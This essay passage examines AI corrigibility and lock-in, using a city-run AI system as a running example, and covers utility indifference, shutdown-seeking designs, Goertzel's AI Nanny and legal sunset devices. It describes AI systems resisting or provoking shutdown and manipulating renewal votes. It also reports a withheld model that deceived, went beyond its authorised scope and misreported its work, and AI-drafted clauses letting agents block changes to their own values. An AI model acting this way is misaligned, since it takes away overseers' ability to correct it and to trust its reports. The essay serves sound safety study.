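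An older proposal is to compensate the system for what it loses when someone switches it off. Too little compensation gives the system a reason to resist shutdown, while too much gives it a reason to provoke shutdown, perhaps by doing harm until someone intervenes.

A fixed reward for shutting down is unlikely to stay right for long. When the city's system expects a future worth 100, a reward of 100 makes shutting down exactly as valuable as continuing. When the reform movement from the earlier example appears, the value of that future falls to 50.3, so shutting down is now worth almost twice as much as continuing.

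Stuart Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adjusts the payment automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the system maximises

U_N if nobody presses the button,

U_S + f if somebody does,

where U_N is the normal goal and U_S rewards a proper shutdown. The correction is

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where E means the value the system expects, given the action it takes before learning whether anyone will press. The first term pays the system what it would have expected without the press, and the second takes away what it expects from shutting down. The two cases are then always worth the same, so the system won't pay even a tiny cost to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues prove this, and also that the system does shut down when somebody presses the button.

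The agent also won't make even a small effort to ensure that a shutdown is complete. In one example from the literature, it writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on command takes any extra effort, the agent leaves that feature out, even if the result scores very badly on U_S, its utility function for shutdown. Similarly, the city council might switch off its AI system and find that the patrol robots the system had programmed were still clearing the square.

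The technique can also reward what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if tails, so its expected value is 5. The agent can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, so that the button stays unpressed only on heads. Because the technique makes the agent value a press as much as the outcome it expects without one, the agent values building the arm at 10, as though the arm prevented tails. The city's system could have a similar reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever the index was about to drop below 90, leaving the council to take over at an especially bad time.

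Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they expect the machinery problem to be harder. Armstrong's own version avoids it, but makes agents behave as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Soares and colleagues argue against penalizing a system for resisting correction. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. If a system gains by misleading the council but is penalized for deception, it has a reason to look for ways of misleading the council that don't meet the definition of deception.

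A more general result suggests that no formula of this kind will be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise the discounted total of one numerical reward. The worlds it covers include ones where shutdown yields zero reward forever and where the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than double the usual maximum. No single reward makes the agent do all of the following in every world of that class: shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, build only subsystems that obey the command, and otherwise do its job well. A designer might still find a reward that works in one particular world, but would have to know in advance which world the system would end up in.

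### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to identify which assumptions about rational choice create the problem. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a reply to his work, he assumes among other things that an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, that it prefers better chances of better results, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. He shows that such an agent acts on its preferences between the results of being on and being off. It will prevent its shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and cause its shutdown if it thinks the reverse.

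Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences between two futures only if it shuts down at the same time in both. If shutdown comes in March either way, the city's system prefers an index of 93 to one of 91. It has no preference between shutting down in March and shutting down in December.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the system were exactly indifferent between March and December, raising the December index by one point would make it prefer December and start avoiding the button in March. Carey found this weakness in a simple form of utility indifference, where the agent avoided the button once doing so brought a trivial benefit. A system that lacks a preference between the two months still lacks one after the one-point improvement, so the designers don't need to set any compensating reward exactly right.

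Gaps in the system's preferences also create problems. Suppose the system could have a December shutdown with an index of 95. It might swap that for March with 93, since it has no preference between shutdowns in different months, and then swap again for December with 93. It would then have an option it ranks below the one it started with. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up would prevent this, but the designers would have to add the rule and get it right. The system also has no reason to spend money repairing a broken shutdown button, because repairs would lower its score at every possible shutdown date and bring about nothing it prefers.

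*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences while learning what they are. Each of the robot's acts has two parts, a shutdown decision and everything else, and its ranking of one part shouldn't depend on its ranking of the other. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one thing makes up for a loss of another. With them, a designer could rank obeying a shutdown order above any amount of success at the robot's other goals.

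*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would do useful work because finishing it would get the system shut down. It would have little reason to make itself permanent, which makes the proposal attractive if the worry is lock-in. The danger is that the system would frighten people into shutting it down sooner. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this problem. They also see an advantage in a system that reveals its dangerous abilities by using them to shut itself down.

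All these proposals concern how a system responds to being shut down or modified. A system with Thornley's preferences would let the council switch it off in March, but until then it would still prefer a higher index to a lower one and would keep refusing permits in order to raise it.

### Switching off the system without changing the city

Suppose the city's system is corrigible in every way that Soares and colleagues describe. After twenty years the council votes to switch it off, and it shuts down within a minute. But nobody knows how to draw up a police roster any more, the bus timetables exist only in the system's database, the permit clerks retired long ago, and the neighbourhood groups that might have run assemblies have dissolved. Within days the council switches the system back on, because the city no longer has the people or records to run without it.

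The council has corrected the AI system but not the society. Nothing resisted the correction, and as in the previous section's account of gradual disempowerment, no AI system had to seize power for this to happen.

The off-switch game can represent this by changing only the value of switching off, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set at 0 as a reference point. If switching off stops the buses and leaves the streets without police, its value might be −30. The informed human will then allow the ban on assemblies even if it is worth −20, because switching the system off would be worse. The system can ask her permission every time and will always get it, so her veto is worthless even though her switch works and her judgement is perfect.

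Reversing the arrangement also tends to become more disruptive over time. Suppose the system's arrangement harms residents by 1 unit a month, and switching the system off in the first year would cause 10 units of disruption. A council that looks ahead only to the end of a four-year term would prevent 48 units of harm by switching it off, so it should. But if the disruption doubles every five years as people forget how to do things themselves, it passes 48 units after a little over eleven years. From then on, each such council would reasonably leave the decision to the next one.

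It isn't obvious what "off" should mean, even for a small machine. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a shutdown signal halfway through constructing a building. If it drops its controls at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, part of it must stay active for hours or days. A city takes much longer to hand over than a building site, so a system running one might need to keep operating, and making most of the decisions, for years after the council had decided to end it.

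The council could run the city without the system for one week a year. The system would lose about 2% of its working time and many buses would run late, but the council would learn whether anyone still knew how to do the work. A corrigible system could help by warning the council when, say, fewer than ten people could still write a roster. The definition by Soares and colleagues comes close to requiring this, because it says a system must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. But they had programmers and shutdown code in mind, so somebody would have to extend the requirement to clerks, records and rival institutions.

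### Who holds the power to correct

A corrigible system accepts correction from particular people. For Soares and colleagues these are its programmers, which makes sense for research on a new machine but leaves open the political question of who should have this control. Suppose the mayor alone controls a city's AI system. He loses an election, refuses to leave and orders the patrol robots to clear the square. A perfectly corrigible system would obey him, and if it tended to object, he could retrain it. Making the system easier to correct would therefore make it easier for him to lock in his own rule.

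One answer is to let the system refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, the document grants Claude a right to refuse and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Such a right would restore some of the protection residents lose when robots replace human police.

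Letting a system refuse illegitimate orders could also make it harder to correct. Suppose the city's system receives 100 orders to change its behaviour over a decade, and two of them are illegitimate. It refuses 90% of the illegitimate orders, but also 5% of the legitimate ones. On average it refuses 1.8 bad orders and 4.9 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes. Letting it refuse might still be worthwhile if the two bad orders were attempts to end elections, but much less so if the system had been trained in a way that made it classify every reform as an attack on public order.

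A compromise is for the system to refuse to act, in this case to clear the square, but not resist being changed or switched off. This avoids the worst result of a mistaken refusal, since the council can always retrain the system. Unfortunately, the mayor can retrain it too, and a new version of the software might take him only an afternoon, whereas to replace human police officers he would have to find several hundred people willing to do the job.

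Anthropic puts "broadly safe" first in its summary of what it wants from current Claude models, meaning that they should not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase of development." The word "appropriate" implies that not everyone who gains control of these mechanisms is entitled to use them. The reference to the current phase suggests that the balance between deference and independent judgement could change later. Who decides that the phase has ended is therefore important for lock-in.

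Anthropic has good reason to want oversight in the meantime. In its constitution, Anthropic attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, and adds that the harmful values may be subtle. A developer could easily miss a subtle fault before release and would then need a way to fix it.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* raises more concerns about the company's own position. It argues that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense, and so constrains the consumer product more than the company. It also reports that in February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", and that Anthropic refused to give up two limits, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In that dispute, the company and the government were deciding what the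 system would refuse to do, and the people it might affect had no direct part in the decision.

The city could divide the power to correct. Any one of the mayor, the council and a court might be able to stop the system, while at least two would have to agree before anyone retrained it. If each had an independent 20% chance of falling into the wrong hands over a decade, there would be about a 10% chance that two of them did. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since a mayor who means to stay in office will try to appoint the judges. (The next section takes up similar safeguards in constitutions.)

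### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work.

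The faults Rai describes matter for corrigibility even though they don't involve an off switch. People can hardly correct a system that misreports its own actions, and Soares and colleagues include honesty towards programmers in the definition of corrigibility. Rai also notes OpenAI's broader warning that its models can sometimes evade human oversight.

Newer models don't always stay within their limits better than older ones. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The later GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but worse at respecting users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It had also improved at finishing complex tasks. Jain said it remains difficult to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within what is permitted. A city council would face the same trade-off,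 because it wants a system that keeps the buses running through a snowstorm but doesn't try to get around a council vote.

OpenAI was able to correct the model when doing so caused fairly little disruption. The company had to cancel a launch, but no customer yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and no city had let its clerks go because of it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

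The decision is good evidence that a developer can act on a fault its tests have found, at some commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence about faults that tests miss, or about a system that has been running a city for twenty years. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight.

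## Social conditions worth fixing, and how to leave them open to change

Someone can dread a static society and still want a few things in it to stay fixed. Suppose the council also instructs its AI system never to find out how any resident voted. Few people would want to reconsider that rule every year, and many would be glad if no later council could get around it.

### Which rules might be worth fixing

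Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time. They also think many groups would agree that certain catastrophes must never happen, such as the use of weapons that could make civilisation collapse. A ban on those weapons has to hold every year. If there were a 1% chance each year that it lapsed and somebody used them, civilisation would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

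They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. For example, if everything in a city is open to change, a mayor is free to abolish elections, and one successful attempt is enough to take away voters' power to reverse it.

MacAskill is warier of locking things in. In a passage from his book quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he argues that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". He thinks it would be even better to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether. But removing that risk permanently seems to require locking in at least one thing, a rule against locking in anything else.

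The main argument against fixing values is that people have so often been wrong about them. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred Congress from banning slave imports and barred any amendment to that clause. Some of the most careful political thinkers of their time helped write it, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to make no comparable mistake. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because older scientists die, rather than because they change their minds, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, a rule that no later generation can change removes an important source of correction.

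This argument counts against some rules much more than others, as a simple model shows. Suppose a rule is either good or bad. If people leave it open, then in each century a good rule has a chance l of giving way to a bad one, and a bad rule has a chance c of giving way to a good one. In the long run, a good rule will be in force for a share

c / (c + l)

of the time. If people fix the rule instead, it is good for ever with probability p, the chance that they got it right. Fixing it does better whenever p is larger than that share. The numbers in the table are invented.

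| Rule | Chance of losing a good rule (l) | Chance of correcting a bad one (c) | Confidence needed to fix it (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on civilisation-ending weapons | 5% | 0% | Anything above 0% |
| Secret ballot | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Limits on street assemblies | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| A complete view of how people should live | 5% | 60% | 92% |

If the weapons ban failed, nobody would be left to restore it, so locking it in makes sense even for people with doubts. The secret ballot is hard to restore once lost, because a ruler who knows how everyone votes can punish those who want it back. Mistaken limits on assemblies are easier to correct, so locking them in is harder to justify.

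The model leaves out the harm that enforcement could do. A power strong enough to stop every weapons programme in the world could also enforce many other things. The value of p also has to be the true chance that the founders are right, which may be far lower than their confidence.

### The claims of the living

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson objected even to good laws if they lasted too long. He held that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but can't bind later generations. Using a mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force and not of right."

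Jefferson's 19-year term is the time it would take for half of the adults alive at its start to die. If everybody lived to 81 and there were equal numbers of adults of every age, that would take 30 years. If medicine put an end to ageing, the term might last for centuries, and AI systems don't age. A society whose members didn't age would need another way to choose an expiry date.

Jefferson thought a power of repeal would leave later generations less free than an expiry rule would, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of repeal. An expiry rule shifts the burden of winning a vote from the people who want to end a law to the people who want to keep it. The holders of the market stalls in the city would therefore much prefer a power of repeal to an expiry rule.

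Madison replied that the living inherit more than bare land. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes him describing the improvements made by the dead as a debt owed by the living who benefit, which they can meet only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. This is plausible for a bridge that residents cross every day and are still paying for, but less so for opinions about street assemblies. Defenders of the city's system could still say that residents owe it to the founders to keep the rules because they enjoy thirty years of quiet streets. But people can owe money or upkeep for what they inherit without having to obey those who left it to them.

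### Leaving a route open

As a middle position, Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution might do well to resist every pressure to change "except for a few endorsed sources of change", such as votes and moral reflection. Endorsed change comes through a route people have agreed to leave open. In the city, such a system would stop a coup, refuse bribes and shut out hackers, but if residents voted to give the streets to assemblies on Saturdays, it would reroute the buses.

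This may require some of the same procedures as locking in more specific values. The system still needs a goal that doesn't drift, but that goal is now to carry out the result of the vote. It would therefore preserve any mistake in the description of the route, just as the earlier system preserved a mistyped 90.

*Living constitutions* (2026) asks which changes to the written principles that developers use to train AI models are permissible, and which are fundamental revisions that need a higher threshold. A change to the process for amending those principles is an obvious candidate.

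Suppose a majority of residents votes to abolish voting. If the AI system obeys, later residents can't change the arrangement by voting, as this majority did. If it refuses, it keeps the founders' choice of voting in place against the majority's wishes. Refusing is easier to defend because the majority can still decide nearly everything else. But it would also prevent residents from replacing elections with something better, such as choosing councillors by lot.

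A compromise is to require two votes in a row, four years apart. If each vote has an independent 5% chance of producing a panicked majority for abolition, a single-vote rule gives abolition a 72% chance over a century of 25 votes. Requiring two in a row cuts this to about 6%. The votes wouldn't be independent in practice, since the winners of the first would spend four years preparing for the second.

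Votes also mean less if the system shapes voters' opinions. AI assistants could keep people from changing their views, and rulers could design a population that endorses them. MacAskill thinks something similar could happen without a dictator. Each generation might design the next to share its moral norms, and a zealot might modify himself so that no evidence could weaken his faith. Everyone could then vote freely and the result might still never change, which would be lock-in by the probability test.

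The council can't simply forbid influence, because nobody's opinions are free of it. It could check whether the system is as popular among residents who get their news elsewhere, and whether its support survives a public debate that its critics help to organise. Relying on moral reflection instead of votes doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody still has to decide whether the reflection was good.

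A procedure for change can also exist in law but never work in practice. Suppose changing the system's goal requires yes votes from 60% of registered voters, and turnout in the city never exceeds 55%. A proposal would fail even if everyone who voted supported it, yet officials could truthfully say that no law prevented a change. A long period without amendments doesn't show whether the procedure works, because contented residents wouldn't amend anything either. The city could test the procedure every few years by using it to try to pass a small, uncontroversial change.

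### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system that would hold civilisation steady for a limited time to delay the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI far more intelligent than people would transform the world. The Nanny would exceed humans in intelligence roughly as much as humans exceed apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of an enormous force of robots. Like a human nanny, it would watch over people while they grew up and then go away. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

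In the 2011 article, Goertzel gives the Nanny these goals:

- a strong inhibition against modifying its goals, or rapidly modifying its intelligence
- a duty to hand over the world, within 200 years, to an AI more intelligent than itself
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
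- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals

Corrigibility researchers try to remove a system's resistance to changing its goals. Goertzel treats that resistance as protection, since a system that keeps its original goals won't adopt the goal of becoming a dictator. He accepts that nobody can specify those goals precisely, and relies on an instruction to be open-minded to catch mistakes. But he admits that the Nanny could misinterpret that instruction too. He replies "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw after the launch, when people could no longer undo it.

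The inhibition against unpopular actions is a useful check, but it is narrower than a vote because it restrains the Nanny without obliging it to carry out a reform that most people want. The Nanny also has to predict what people would think, and opposition from 55% of them might not count as a strong majority.

According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligent AI that is reliably friendly to people. Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being significantly easier to build. He may be right that goals are easier to preserve in a system that doesn't radically improve itself, but people would still have to choose goals they could live with for 200 years.

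### What a handover date does

A fixed term helps, because opponents can wait for it to end. MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) recommends requiring major new laws and institutions to be reauthorised after a period such as 20 years. He gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

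Intelsat's member governments kept their own power throughout. After 200 years under the Nanny, nobody alive would have any experience of running the world. Control would pass to another AI system rather than back to people, and the only quality Goertzel's list requires of that system is greater intelligence.

Somebody would have to build this successor while the Nanny was under orders to prevent threatening technologies. The Nanny would therefore have to judge whether an extremely powerful AI was a threat or its replacement. The handover rule postpones the hardest decision from the launch to the handover, and leaves the Nanny in a strong position to make it.

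The founders could require every successor to keep certain guarantees. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this method as a way for the United States to assure other countries that its AI systems won't help to trample on them. Each system would refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. The paper warns that steering AI behaviour across many generations would be very hard. It also warns that the method deliberately suppresses people's ability to modify a system's goals, and that somebody could use it to lock in malicious principles. Such guarantees could also pass on the founders' mistakes, though a handover without them protects nothing.

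The end date may also be postponed. If people still hadn't solved the hard problems after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again. If the chance of a relaunch were 80% at the end of each term, the Nanny would rule for 1,000 years on average. If people solved the problems after only 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait another 180.

### How people have tried to bind the future

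People have used several legal devices to make rules outlast their authors, or to prevent this. A sunset clause, for example, gives a law an expiry date. The table lists some well-known cases.

| Rule | How long it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unamendable protection of the US slave trade (1789) | 19 years | It expired, and Congress banned imports from the first permitted day |
| Unamendable federal form of government in Mexico (1824) | 12 years | A new constitution replaced it |
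| Unamendable ban on re-electing presidents in Honduras (1982) | 33 years | The Supreme Court set it aside |
| Unamendable protection of human dignity and democracy in Germany (1949) | 77 years so far | It is still in force |
| US Sedition Act, with a sunset clause (1798) | Under 3 years | Congress let it expire |
| British income tax, which Parliament must keep renewing (1842) | 184 years so far | Parliament keeps renewing it |
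| Whites-only admissions at Girard College, under a perpetual trust (1848) | 120 years | Federal courts ended them |

A handful of famous cases can't give an average lifespan, but they show that permanent wording doesn't guarantee a rule's survival. Officials could be removed under the Honduran constitution just for proposing to change the ban on presidential re-election, yet judges got rid of the ban without using the amendment procedure. Sunset clauses are no more predictable. The Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government, lapsed at the end of the presidency it had protected, while Britain still has an income tax that few people there know is temporary.

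Girard College shows how a private person can fix a social condition in place. The merchant Stephen Girard left his fortune to a school in Philadelphia for poor white orphan boys. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that the city's board of trustees could not turn away Black pupils. Pennsylvania judges then replaced the board with private trustees, who kept excluding Black pupils until a federal appeals court ended the policy in 1968.

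Starting in 1682, English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to limit this kind of control over private property. The classic rule voids a future gift unless it is certain to take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the owner made the gift. Like Jefferson's 19 years, this period depends on human lifespans. Charitable trusts such as Girard's can still last indefinitely. Since the 1980s, several American states have abolished or relaxed the rule, partly to compete with each other for trust business.

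Most of these safeguards relied on human officials. Judges reinterpreted old texts, legislators had to vote, and police and clerks stopped enforcing a law when it lapsed. Officials also retired or died, and their successors had made no promise to the founders. Germany's constitutional judges, for instance, serve a single term of twelve years.

An AI-run institution could lose all of this. If it followed MacAskill's scheme and reloaded the original system to check later ones, it would be as if Stephen Girard interpreted his own will for ever. In place of the officials, the institution would need judges from outside the system who served limited terms and could overrule the system's reading of its goal. It would also need a technical cut-off that ended the system's control of the buses and patrol robots on the day its authority lapsed. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power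 in the age of AI, similarly proposes that AI systems lose their authority to make decisions unless somebody renews it, and that independent bodies with subpoena power oversee them. It also proposes publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that people and governments don't depend entirely on companies.

People should probably write these provisions themselves. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines legal clauses that AI agents drafted in 40 sessions. The agents wrote 86 clauses about ending an agent, spread across 38 of the sessions, but only 18 specify who may do it. Another 27 require "due process" or something similar without naming anyone to decide the case. Some of the agents' clauses would require an agent's consent before anyone rewrote its values, which would let it block its own correction.

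### A new goal for the city

The council could replace its one-line instruction with the following:

- Keep the public-order index at or above 90 for five years. Then hand control to the city manager, unless residents have voted to renew this instruction.
- Give a review body of 15 residents any record it asks for, and follow its rulings on what counts as disorder.
- Do not hinder any march, meeting or petition about changing this instruction, and do not count it in the index. Carry out the result of any ballot on the subject.

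The expiry date makes residents reconsider the target. It also weakens the system's incentive to interfere, but the earlier calculation assumed that the system received nothing after five years. If the system also counts rewards from renewed terms, its future is worth 62.3 months of reward with a 50% chance of renewal each time and 89.2 with a 90% chance. It would then gain about 27 months of reward by raising the chance from 50% to 90%, perhaps by publicising every burglary in the weeks before the vote. The engineers would have to make sure that the system's reward ended with its term. The city manager would also need staff who could run the buses, or residents would have no choice but to renew the instruction.

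Five years might also be too long. At the pace *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, five years would bring more than fifty years of technological progress. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This would keep up with AI better, but the city's system could postpone its own expiry by computing less.

The review body deals with outdated rules. It could decide, for example, that street assemblies no longer count as disorder. However, it learns about the city mostly from the system. Suppose the system made 5% of its permit refusals for bad reasons. A random sample of 60 refusals would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad refusal, but if the system chose the sample, the chance could be zero. The body therefore needs direct access to the records and someone who can draw a random sample. It would also attract people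 who wanted to control the city, since eight of its members could redefine disorder. Choosing members by lot for short terms would make them harder to corrupt, but inexperienced members might rely heavily on the system's advice.

The protected route stops the system from refusing permits to the campaign that wants to change its goal. It also removes much of the incentive to refuse them, because the campaign's marches no longer lower the index. However, a gang could register a planned fight as a meeting about constitutional reform. If the system decides which registrations are genuine, it regains much of its power to refuse permits. The review body could decide instead, but it would have to do so within a day or two, because a permit issued after the ballot is useless.

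A later council might try to delete the protected route, so the council could require two ballots, held four years apart, to remove it. That would protect the route from a brief period of public anger. But if the clause had a serious flaw, residents would have to live with it for at least four years after first voting to remove it.
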